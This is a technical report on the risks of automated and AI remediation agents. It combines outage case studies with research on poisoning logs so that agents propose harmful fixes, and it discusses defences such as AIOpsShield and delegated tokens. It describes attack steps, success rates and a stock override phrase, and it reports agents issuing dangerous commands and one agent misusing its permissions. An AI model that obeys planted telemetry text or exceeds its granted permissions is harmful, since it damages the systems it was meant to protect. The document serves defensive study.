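At the time, GitHub kept each group of databases on one primary server, which accepted changes, and several replicas, which copied them. A program called Orchestrator watched these servers. If a primary failed, Orchestrator promoted a replica to replace it, a step known as failover. Copies of Orchestrator ran at several sites and voted on what to do, so that one copy with a faulty connection could not trigger a failover by itself.

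At 22:52 UTC on 21 October, maintenance work on optical equipment cut the link between GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast and its network hub there. The copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach one another, so they formed a majority and promoted databases on the West Coast. Voting makes the copies agree on a decision, but they still can't distinguish a data centre behind a broken link from one that has lost power.

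When the link came back, GitHub's applications immediately began to write to the new primaries. The East Coast servers still held a few seconds of changes they had never copied west, 954 of them in one of the busiest groups. Each coast now had data the other lacked, so GitHub could not simply switch back. By the time its database engineers joined the response, the West Coast servers had taken nearly 40 minutes of new writes.

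GitHub decided to protect the data and accept a longer outage. Applications on the East Coast had to send most database calls across the country, which made the service unusable for many people. Engineers rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups of several terabytes, which took hours to transfer and load. GitHub says it lost no user data, although it was still reconciling some writes by hand when it published the report. About 200,000 notifications to outside systems expired while waiting to be sent, and GitHub dropped them.

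No permission check would have stopped this failover, because Orchestrator had full authority to promote those servers and, in GitHub's words, "behaved as configured". GitHub's remedy was to stop Orchestrator from promoting a primary in a different region. If GitHub really lost its main data centre, people would then presumably have to order the failover themselves. A longer wait before failover would also have prevented the accident, since the link was down for less than a minute, but it would have prolonged the outage in every genuine database failure. Requiring human approval might have worked too, because engineers took until 23:02 to work out what state the databases were in, and by then the network had been healthy for about nine minutes.

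An AI agent could make the same mistake. If host O lost its connection to D, an agent on O would get no response from the database and might promote a replica while W kept writing to the original. More telemetry would help only if some of it came from W's side of the break.

### Two processes that overwrite each other

Automation can also fail when each program's action makes sense but the actions happen in the wrong order. In October 2025, a failure of this kind took down DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on this database service.

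The fault was in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that translates internet names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that this software adds new capacity to the directory and routes traffic around failed hardware. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers (machines that spread traffic across servers) that should receive requests. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the system still works if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

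On the night of 19 October the following happened:

1. One Enactor passed this check and began to apply its plan, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At about the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan there with its old one.
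5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and every network address for the service vanished from the directory.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan, so the automation could not correct the error. Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the DNS entries by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began. Other services were affected into the afternoon.

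The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. Repeating the check at the moment of each write would have stopped the old plan. A rule that the clean-up must never delete a plan in use, or that no change may leave a major service without any addresses, would have prevented the loss of addresses. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. Human approval would hardly have been practical, because the software maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records and has to update them frequently.

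Remediation agents face the same hazard, and slow steps make it worse. Suppose the agent on O lists the old files on D, and the engineer approves their deletion half an hour later. In the meantime, a backup script may have started using one of them. The approval would be genuine but based on an earlier state of the disk.

### Corrections that deepen an outage

Other automatic corrections made the same AWS outage worse. Operators usually design and test a correction assuming that the rest of the system works, which is often untrue during a large incident.

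After the DNS repair, AWS could start new virtual machines again, but their network settings took a long time to arrive. The health-check system for AWS's Network Load Balancers tested these machines too early, found them unreachable and took them out of service, then put them back when a later test succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system. This triggered another automatic response, which moved traffic away from entire zones and took working machines out of use. Engineers turned this response off at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped.

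As at GitHub, the detector reacted to a real symptom and drew the wrong conclusion. AWS, however, is adding a different kind of safeguard, a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. It is based on the assumption that a sudden, apparent failure of most machines is more likely to be a measurement error, or at least a problem that removing machines won't fix.

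Automatic remediation backfired in another way in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. When the credentials on a Redshift host expire without renewal, automation replaces the host with a new virtual machine. During the outage AWS could not launch new machines, so the replacements stalled halfway, leaving the affected databases in a "modifying" state and unable to answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. but did not finish restoring the databases until 4:05 a.m. the next day, nearly 26 hours after they had repaired the DNS. If the software had confirmed that a new machine was available before starting each replacement, it would at least not have added a stalled replacement to the original problem.

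An AI agent might compound an error in this way too. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make the situation worse by taking further actions based on it. Abdelwahab makes a similar claim about agents that try to repair their own mistakes. Neither gives a documented case, and the PocketOS agent isn't one, because it did its damage with one request. But unless the number of attempts is limited, an agent that investigates again whenever an alert persists, as Google's does, has more chances to repeat an error than a script that runs once.

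### Errors by a model and errors by ordinary automation

GitHub and AWS could each trace their failure to a setting or a flaw in the code and fix it, so the same fault should not recur. The PocketOS deletion had no equivalent line of code to correct, because nobody had written the action or meant the model to combine that token with that API call. PocketOS could reword its instructions, but it couldn't be sure that the model would follow them next time. Railway changed what the API allowed. The Kiro case is harder to classify because the public record doesn't establish how much the agent's choice contributed.

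The two kinds of error also call for different checks. Narrower permissions would have blocked the PocketOS deletion and, on either account of what happened, the one at Amazon. They would have helped little at GitHub or in the DynamoDB failure, where the software needed its permissions to do its assigned job. Those failures called for a check on the system's current state or a limit on the size of the change. A remediation agent needs both kinds of check because it can choose an action outside its task or carry out a permitted one at the wrong moment.

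We can't tell from these cases which kind of error is more common. Ordinary automation caused the larger outages among them, but it also runs far more systems and has done so for much longer. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more frequent with AI tools, but it has not published figures that would let others check. Security companies suggest the opposite. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of Check Point hints at "many more incidents" that companies have kept quiet, but he gives no count, and his employer sells security products. Public databases can't resolve the question either, because they depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database lists several articles about Kiro in one entry, most retelling the Financial Times story, so counting articles would count the same failure several times.

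## Can an attacker turn remediation against the hosts it protects?

No attacker caused the losses at PocketOS, GitHub and AWS, but an attacker can cause such damage in two ways. They can mislead a remediation agent about a fault, so that it chooses a harmful fix and applies it with its valid credentials. Or they can take over a controller and use it to send harmful commands to its hosts. Most evidence that agents can be misled this way comes from researchers' tests, while criminals and state-linked groups have been attacking controllers for years.

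### Telemetry that outsiders help to write

An outsider can mislead an agent because the systems the agent watches record what outsiders send them. W's log records requested addresses and browser names, and may also keep the username from a failed login. If W passes a visitor's input to the database and the database rejects it, D's error message may quote the input. Engineers want these details because they help explain errors.

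*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes cloud telemetry as partly "adversary authored". Cloud providers correctly record file names and browser names word for word, even when an attacker chose them. The paper proposes separating the fields the provider generates from those the client supplies. Software would then shorten the client's fields, neutralise special characters and mark the result as data before a language model reads it. The paper acknowledges that its prototype, an agent that investigates intrusions, does little of this yet.

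Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in data that a language model will later read, hoping the model will act on it. On the web, the attacker has to get the model to visit a particular page, but *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that getting text into logs takes no extra effort, because the system records whatever traffic it receives. A single request can contain both an attempted break-in and a harmless explanation for it.

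The text of a malicious request can still reach an agent after the request is blocked. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, the security start-up Tenet demonstrated an attack called Ghostjacking. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, a log or alert records the blocked request word for word, and an agent that later reads the record carries out the instructions in it. The security company Eye Security found a related weakness in OpenClaw, an AI agent that reads its own logs to troubleshoot problems. OpenClaw stored parts of outsiders' web requests unchanged in those logs. Its maintainers fixed this before Eye Security published the finding, and in Eye Security's test the agent noticed the planted text and raised an alert.

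Outsiders can influence metrics as well as text. A burst of failing requests raises W's error rate, which may be enough to trigger the agent.

### How a false cause leads to a harmful fix

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, tested whether an outsider could exploit this to control a remediation. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.) Their attacker has no account on the target and doesn't know which model or agent it uses. In outline, the attack runs as follows:

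1. The attacker examines the public website to learn what software it runs, then picks a harmful change that could pass for a repair.
2. The attacker sends requests that fail, so that the system logs text of the attacker's choosing. The text names a false cause for the errors and recommends the harmful change as the fix.
3. The errors trigger an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs, accepts the false cause and proposes the recommended fix.
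5. If someone or something applies the fix, the attacker exploits the weakness it creates.

The planted text offers a quick answer to the question the agent is already working on, rather than telling it to abandon its task. The researchers call this method "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts towards a goal. On the example hosts, a visitor might make W log a claim that its errors come from the current version of PostgreSQL and will stop if D returns to an older one. The older version would have a security flaw that the visitor knows how to exploit. If an agent with permission to change D's software installed that version, the visitor could get into D without stealing a credential.

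The researchers ran the attack on three demonstration applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel reservation service. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both designs alternate between reasoning and using tools, and Flash also supervises its own workflow and takes past failures into account. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three harmful fixes: adding a malicious source of software packages, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times on a freshly installed system, for 180 trials.

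On average the agent proposed the attacker's fix in 90% of trials. (The paper separately counts 20 failed runs, which would make it 89%.)

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel reservations 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful fix | Downgrade 93%, package source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

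The hotel service was the hardest target, mainly because an outsider can influence only its request traces, which store web addresses in an encoded form that garbles the planted text. A few entries were evidently enough in the online shop, where the attack succeeded in 92% of trials even though only about 5% of the attacker's requests left any text in the telemetry.

Ordinary prompt injection never got the agent to propose the harmful fix. The researchers replaced their tailored text with ten stock phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, each followed by the fix. They ran each phrase three times on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and recommended countermeasures, and in most of the others it ignored the text. The researchers made this comparison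 on only one combination, but ordinary injection is unlikely to do better on the others, which were harder to attack.

Pandey and Bhujang found a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, acting as a security analyst. Blunt orders never got it to label a malicious log entry as harmless, but a false claim to come from an administrator worked 68% of the time when the model had no special protection. Both results suggest that developers have trained models to resist the best-known phrases, and that text that reads like normal operations work gets past that training.

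Planted text also gets past filters meant to detect prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of these filters on the agents' input. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted text, and DataSentinel, a research tool, caught 15%.

### What the 90% measures

A trial counted as a success when the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's, so the figure measures how often the agent made bad proposals. How often the attack would cause damage also depends on whether those proposals are carried out, and an agent with narrow permissions might be unable to do so.

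A human reviewer might also reject it, but the agents made that harder by often adding accurate details to the false cause. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and included it in the diagnosis, although the attacker had not supplied it. An engineer who checked the version number would find it correct and might trust the rest. Pasquini and colleagues did not test how often engineers would approve such proposals.

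Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether the two fixes matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a judge with a 10% error rate would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. However, the task was simple, and even with that error rate the attack would have succeeded in a large majority of trials.

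The set-up favoured the attacker in that the attacker's own requests caused the errors that set off the alert, and the applications had no real fault for the agent to find instead of the planted one. If D's disk really were full, the agent would have some evidence of that. However, the attack did not depend on an alert. In 15 further trials with Flash and GPT-4.1, the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead, and it still proposed the attacker's fix 11 times.

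An attacker may also want to prevent remediation. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text made their model recommend no action on a genuine attack. With no protection, the two most effective methods succeeded in 34% and 39% of cases. Summaries were more vulnerable. When the planted text imitated the end of a log entry followed by an official verdict, 96% of the model's summaries left out the attack, played it down or judged it harmless. An engineer who read only the summary would have no reason to look further. Telling the model that log fields are untrusted, filtering suspicious phrases and restricting its answers to fixed forms all lowered the average success rate, from 26.6% with no protection to 11.8% with the best of these defences.

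### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, and Pasquini and colleagues found the newer of the two harder to fool. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reports a similar test of eight models, run by an independent researcher in April 2026. Shah planted commands in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build records, and asked each model to investigate and fix the problem. The 32 planted texts, each tried five times, gave 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

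| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command when nothing was planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
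| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The two Claude models look much safer than the others in the first column of figures, but less clearly so in the last two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials with an attack and in none of the 50 without one. The planted text therefore seems to have affected the model's behaviour, even though the model usually identified it as suspicious. In more than half of the trials where Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command, it issued exactly the planted one. It also issued dangerous commands in 18% of the trials where nothing was planted, so it can be risky without an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes spotted a malicious part of a command, removed it and issued the rest. Shah sorted the commands with simple text patterns that nobody has validated, so the second column in particular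 is approximate.

An instruction to investigate and report without fixing anything cut the rate of exact execution to 2% or less for every model except Llama, where it was still 30%. An agent that has to apply fixes can't work under that instruction, but operators can give it to an agent that only diagnoses and have something else apply the fixes. Commercial filters again did badly. Google's missed all 32 texts, Microsoft's caught one, and Amazon's doesn't inspect what tools return to the model. The filters recognised the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format.

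Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time in Pasquini and colleagues' study and 52.5% of the time in Shah's. Shah counted only exact copies of a command, while Pasquini and colleagues counted any equivalent fix and tailored their attack text to each application. Shah's low figures may therefore understate what a tailored attack would achieve against the same models.

A low attack success rate also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can keep sending requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 60% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but the attacker can vary the wording.

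Tenet's work is another reason not to treat Sonnet's 0% as immunity. According to SC Media, Tenet got Claude Code, a coding agent, to run an attacker's software package while using Sonnet 4.6. The instruction was in a false entry in Datadog, a monitoring service, and Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys that would let outsiders submit such entries. The demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does, and Tenet sells protection against it. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled lab tests.

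In June 2026 Tenet reported a related technique, tested outside the laboratory, that sends false error reports to Sentry, a service that collects errors from websites. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says AI assistants at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm, ran Tenet's harmless test code. These were developers' coding assistants, and operations agents may have tighter controls. Sentry added a content filter, but Shah's results with filters suggest it will stop only some attempts.

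### Removing outsiders' text before the agent reads it

Since models and filters can't reliably recognise planted text, Pasquini and colleagues propose keeping all outsiders' text away from the agent, harmful or not. Their defence, AIOpsShield, exploits the regular structure of telemetry. A given program produces a limited set of log messages, and most of each message is fixed. An operator prepares it before the agent goes into service:

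1. A crawler lists the pages and functions that accept input from outside. Engineers can add any that it misses.
2. A second program sends deliberately faulty requests with a unique marker in every field an outsider could fill.
3. AIOpsShield searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Wherever the marker turns up, outsiders can write.
4. For each such free-text entry, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed text from the variable fields and gives each field a name. Fields that contained the marker count as untrusted. Software tests the template on sample entries and sends it back for correction if it fails.

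Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each piece of telemetry with the templates and replaces untrusted values with neutral labels, such as "User#12" for a username. The same value always receives the same label, so the agent can still trace fifty errors to one user. The original logs stay intact for human investigators.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

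This is a strong result against that attack. But AIOpsShield finds untrusted fields with the same crawler and request generator that the attack uses to plant its text, so it was likely to find the fields the attack used. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and searched for fields it had missed. They argue that such an attacker would be at a disadvantage because the defender can consult the application's source code, but the attacker can also read that code if the software is open source, as PostgreSQL is.

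If an outsider's text appears in a field that nobody mapped, the agent still reads it unchanged. A software update that adds a new log message could create such a field, which would stay unmapped until someone repeats the preparation. Some messages may also have no regular structure for a template to capture. Because a language model writes the templates, the researchers recommend checking them by hand.

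AIOpsShield also cleans only telemetry, so an attacker can bypass it by installing a malicious tool for the agent or tampering with its other sources, such as tickets, runbooks, on-call notes and chat transcripts. Bilal and colleagues class these sources as untrusted input that must never authorise a privileged action directly. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026), which summarises their survey, describes two ways to abuse the documents an agent consults. An attacker can corrupt runbooks and records of past incidents to bias the diagnosis, or flood the collection with documents that make the model refuse to continue, stalling the response during a real incident. Most of these documents have no fixed structure that software could use to separate trustworthy text from the rest.

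Removing visitors' text could also hide a clue. If W failed only on addresses containing an unusual character, the label would conceal the detail the agent needed. The agent could then hand the incident to a person, who can still read the original log. Pasquini and colleagues tested an agent with and without AIOpsShield on 12 benchmark tasks, three times each, and it succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without. But the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and visitors' input has little bearing on either.

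### Taking over the controller

Someone who misleads an agent can obtain only actions that look like repairs and that the agent has permission to request. An attacker who takes over a controller doesn't need to persuade anything and can do whatever the controller can do on every managed host, because those hosts already accept its commands.

Salt, an open-source tool from SaltStack, resembles AWS's Systems Manager. A central server, the master, sends commands to a program that normally runs as root on each host. In 2020 the security company F-Secure disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a master over the network send commands through it without logging in. SaltStack had already released a fix, but within days intruders broke into masters whose owners had not installed it, including those of the publishing platform Ghost and of LineageOS, a free version of Android. At Ghost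 they used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, which overloaded them and revealed the intrusion.

Kaseya's VSA is a controller that IT service companies use to manage their customers' computers. In July 2021 the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in VSA servers and sent ransomware to the managed machines, disguised as a software update. Kaseya said that the attack directly compromised fewer than 60 of its own customers. Because many of these were service companies, the ransomware reached up to 1,500 businesses that they served, most of which had probably never dealt with Kaseya. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working.

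Both groups exploited flaws in the controller's software. The attackers who struck Stryker, a US medical technology company, on 11 March 2026, however, apparently logged in as administrators. Stryker confirmed that an attack on its Microsoft environment had disrupted its network worldwide, and said that no ransomware was involved. Employees reported losing all the data on their devices. The attackers seem to have used Microsoft Intune, a service for managing laptops and phones that can erase them remotely, for instance after a theft.

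The attackers probably used Intune in the Stryker attack, though the public evidence is partly indirect. Krebs on Security's *Iran-Backed Hackers Claim Wiper Attack on Medtech Firm Stryker* (2026) cites an anonymous source who described the remote-wipe command. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Cisco's security researchers also consider it likely that the attackers entered the Intune console. The best evidence is an alert on securing Intune and similar systems, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued after the attack. The alert gives specific advice on device wipes, and both Stryker and Microsoft contributed to it.

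The details are less certain. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* repeats an unnamed source's report that the intruders compromised an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new account with the highest privileges, and erased almost 80,000 devices within hours. Handala, the group that claimed responsibility, said it had erased more than 200,000. The security company Palo Alto Networks links Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry. Handala also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but TechRadar reports that investigators found no evidence of this.

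Data-wiping attacks usually rely on malicious software, which security products can look for. In this case, the attackers appear to have used a standard function of a legitimate service, and each device carried out a command from its controller. The controller also reached devices the company didn't own. An employee quoted by the Irish Examiner said that people who had Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones lost the data on those phones too. The controller did not reach Stryker's medical products, which the company said remained safe to use. But Stryker's electronic ordering system was down, and staff had to take orders manually.

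Attackers have continued to target controllers and the companies behind them. In October 2026 ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service companies, suspended its Cloud Backup service. Jones (2026) reports in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* that some of those companies said an attacker had used compromised credentials to enter their customers' environments. In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft attributes the intrusion to a group it calls Storm-0940 and says the group used an AI agent system named ARTEX to speed up the work. As in the Kaseya case, one supplier's access made it possible to reach many organisations.

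An attacker may not need a controller if a single automation identity has broad enough access. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attackers who compromised service principals, the identities that Microsoft's Azure cloud gives to software. The attackers used these identities to explore the victims' cloud resources, delete some of those resources and obtain more credentials.

### What each attack needs and what stops it

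| | Misleading the agent | Taking over the controller |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to put text where the agent will read it | An administrator's credential or a flaw in the controller |
| What the attacker can do | Obtain actions that look like repairs and that the agent may request | Send any command the compromised account or server allows |
| Hosts at risk | The agent's reach | The controller's reach |
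| Whose name the logs give | The agent's | An administrator's or the controller's |
| Defences specific to the attack | Replacing outsiders' text, separating diagnosis from execution | Prompt security updates, no open access from the internet, logins that resist phishing |

Misleading an agent takes less access than taking over a controller, since a visitor to W can try it with ordinary web requests. But it is less predictable, because the model may ignore the text and the attacker may never learn what the agent did. Taking over a controller is harder, but once done, it works every time.

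The two attacks need different defences. A misled agent has logged in correctly, so a stronger login on O or D would not stop it. Cleaning the telemetry would not have helped Stryker, because the attacker did not need to deceive a model.

Narrow permissions limit the harm from both a misled agent and an intruder in the controller. An agent limited to D's archive directory could not carry out a planted recommendation to downgrade PostgreSQL. At Stryker, an administrator's account that could erase devices in only one office would have limited the harm, at least until the intruders created a more powerful account. CISA and Microsoft recommend giving each administrative role only the permissions it needs, and requiring a second administrator to approve sensitive actions such as wipes. A restricted list of commands, enforced outside the model, also limits what a misled agent can do, but it limits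 an intruder in the controller only if the hosts, or another system the intruder doesn't control, enforce it.

The two attacks become one when a remediation agent holds a credential for a controller. If the agent on O is allowed to send any command to every host through Systems Manager, a visitor who misleads it can affect them all without compromising the controller. The planted text would still have to make a fleet-wide change look like a sensible repair, but a recommendation to apply the same downgrade to every database server could easily look like one. Agents that pass work to one another create a similar risk. Tenet's researchers noted that an attack could spread from agent to agent, according to SC Media.

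## How should an agent prove who it is and obtain permission on another host?

If a visitor to W misleads the agent on O, the harm depends largely on the credential the agent presents to D. The operations team can set up that credential in four ways.

The quickest way is to let the agent use an engineer's key. This puts the wrong name in D's log, as described earlier, and the team can't block the agent without also blocking the engineer. Current products still work this way for some connections. A guide in Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of blog posts about the company's operations agent, recommends connecting the agent to Atlassian's ticketing tools with a personal API token. The token has the permissions of the employee who created it and works until somebody revokes it.

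The team can instead create a service account, which belongs to software and usually has a password or key that lasts for months or years. This keeps the engineer's name out of D's log, but several programs often share one account, so it may be impossible to tell from the log whether the agent or a backup script acted. A long-lived key can also end up in a forgotten file, as PocketOS's token did.

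Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems, because D can log the agent by name and administrators can revoke only the agent's access. But anyone who can instruct the agent can then use its permissions. Microsoft warns customers that if its agent has broad permissions, it can give people access to resources they shouldn't have. The agent is then a confused deputy acting for a colleague instead of an outsider. Microsoft suggests setting up separate agents, with separate identities, for different groups of users.

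Under delegation, the credential names both the agent and the person it acts for, so D can take both into account.

| Arrangement | Permissions D applies | Name in D's log | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's credential | The engineer's | The engineer | Revoke the engineer's credential |
| Service account | The account's | The account, which programs may share | Revoke the account, which stops every program using it |
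| Agent's own identity | The agent's | The agent | Revoke the agent's identity |
| Delegation | Those the agent and the person both have | Both | Revoke the agent's identity and let its current tokens expire |

Delegation depends on the agent having its own identity, since a token can't otherwise name it.

### Short-lived identities for programs

A program can prove its identity with a secret stored on its host, but an intruder can copy the secret. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) replaces the stored secret with a service that vouches for the program. NIST names it, along with SPIRE, the software that implements it, as one way to identify and authenticate agents. On the example hosts, SPIRE would work roughly as follows:

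1. A central SPIRE server confirms that O is the machine it claims to be, for instance from a document that the cloud provider signs for each virtual machine.
2. An administrator registers a description of the remediation agent, such as a process on O that runs a particular program file under a particular user account.
3. When the agent starts, it asks a SPIRE component on O for an identity. The component asks the operating system which account and file the process is using, and compares the answer with the description.
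4. If they match, the agent receives a signed certificate with its name. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the component replaces it before it expires.

A stolen certificate therefore soon stops working. The name grants no permissions, so D's administrators still have to decide what the agent may do. SPIRE checks only which process is making the request, so it won't stop an agent that has been misled, or an intruder with root access on O who runs code as that process.

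### A token that names the agent and the person

Token exchange is a standard way to add the person. It extends OAuth, the widely used standard by which one service gives another limited access without sharing a password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, adopted it in 2020 as RFC 8693. The agent would use it like this:

1. The on-call engineer signs in to the operations tool and approves the clean-up, and the tool gives the agent a token that represents her.
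2. The agent sends this token to a token service, together with its own SPIFFE identity. It asks for permission to delete archived files on D.
3. The token service verifies both identities, applies its own policy and issues a new token that only D should accept.
4. The agent presents the new token to D, which checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time.

T-Systems' *OBO Token Exchange* describes an agent platform that combines the two standards in this way. (OBO is short for "on behalf of".) The token for D might contain:

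| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | The on-call engineer | The person the agent acts for |
| act (actor) | The remediation agent on O | The program making the request |
| aud (audience) | The clean-up service on D | The only recipient that should accept the token |
| scope | Delete files in the archive directory | The permitted action |
| exp (expiry) | 14:10, five minutes after issue | When the token stops working |
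| jti (token ID) | A unique number, copied into the approval record | A way to match D's log to the approval |

The log can then record which agent acted, for whom and with what authority, as Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* explains. If the agent passes the work to another agent, the new token can list the earlier actor inside the current actor's entry. Under RFC 8693, recipients are to treat earlier actors as information only and base access decisions on the subject and the current actor. T-Systems limits the length of the chain, by default to four for incident response.

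The standard also allows a token that names no actor. Such a token would identify only the engineer to D, so using it amounts to borrowing her credential for a few minutes.

An ordinary SSH server can't read the token, so the team could install a small clean-up service on D that can, or have the token service issue a short-lived SSH certificate instead. OpenSSH logs the certificate's ID, which could contain both names. Some databases can use delegated tokens directly. According to Microsoft's *Data API builder (DAB) 2.0 with SQL MCP Server OBO support* (2026), Azure SQL can identify the user who caused a query. Previously it could identify only the service that sent it.

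Token formats differ between vendors. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security company Semperis, decoded a token that Microsoft's identity service, Entra, had issued to an agent acting for a user. The token named the agent in the fields for an application and the user in separate fields, so a host must know Microsoft's format to log both correctly.

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, although other standards can tie a token to a key that only the agent holds. Identra's *What is the OAuth on-behalf-of flow for AI agents?* points out that naming an actor in a token doesn't provide an automatic way to revoke it. A token should therefore last only about as long as the job needs.

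### The intersection rule

RFC 8693 specifies how to request a delegated token, but leaves the token service to decide how much authority to put in it. A safe rule is to allow an action only if the agent, the person and the task all permit it:

allowed = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Suppose the task is to free space on D.

| Action | Agent | Engineer | Task | Result |
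|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files in D's archive directory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Move D's data to another disk | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Enlarge D's disk | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Restart W | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The agent's limit keeps delegation from giving it everything the engineer can do. The engineer's limit keeps a junior employee who isn't allowed to enlarge the disk from having the agent do it. The task's limit stops the agent from using a real permission for an unrelated purpose. The PocketOS agent misused a permission in this way.

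Ordinary OAuth delegation can make authorisation depend on both the agent and the person. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, an agent in Entra needs its own delegated permissions as well as the user's consent. In Identra's example of an assistant that fetches a contract, the document service checks both the delegated permission and the employee's own access to that contract.

Deciding an agent's permissions in advance is hard because nobody knows at the start of an incident what the fix will be. NIST asks how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable". One answer is for the agent to diagnose the fault with a read-only token, then request a second token for the specific fix.

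The rule also assumes there is a person to include. If an alert starts the agent at 3 a.m. and no one is awake to approve the repair, the nearest equivalent is whoever authorised that class of repair in advance. It would be inaccurate to name the on-call engineer in the token, since she hasn't delegated anything. The token could instead name the standing rule that permits the repair and the owner of that rule.

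### Tokens that can only become narrower

When one agent passes work to another, the recipient should not end up with more authority than the sender. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that enforces this with tokens based on Hardy's capabilities. A policy engine outside the model issues a token for each tool call. The token specifies an agent, a session, an action, a resource, a declared purpose, a number of calls and an expiry time. A gateway in front of the tool checks the token before forwarding the call.

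The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. For example, the purpose must be on the policy's list for that tool, and the new token must not create a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already has. The purpose only ties the token to a use the policy allows, and isn't evidence of good intentions, because the model supplies it.

An agent can derive a token for a second agent from its own. If the original has action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, the derived token must satisfy:

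a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

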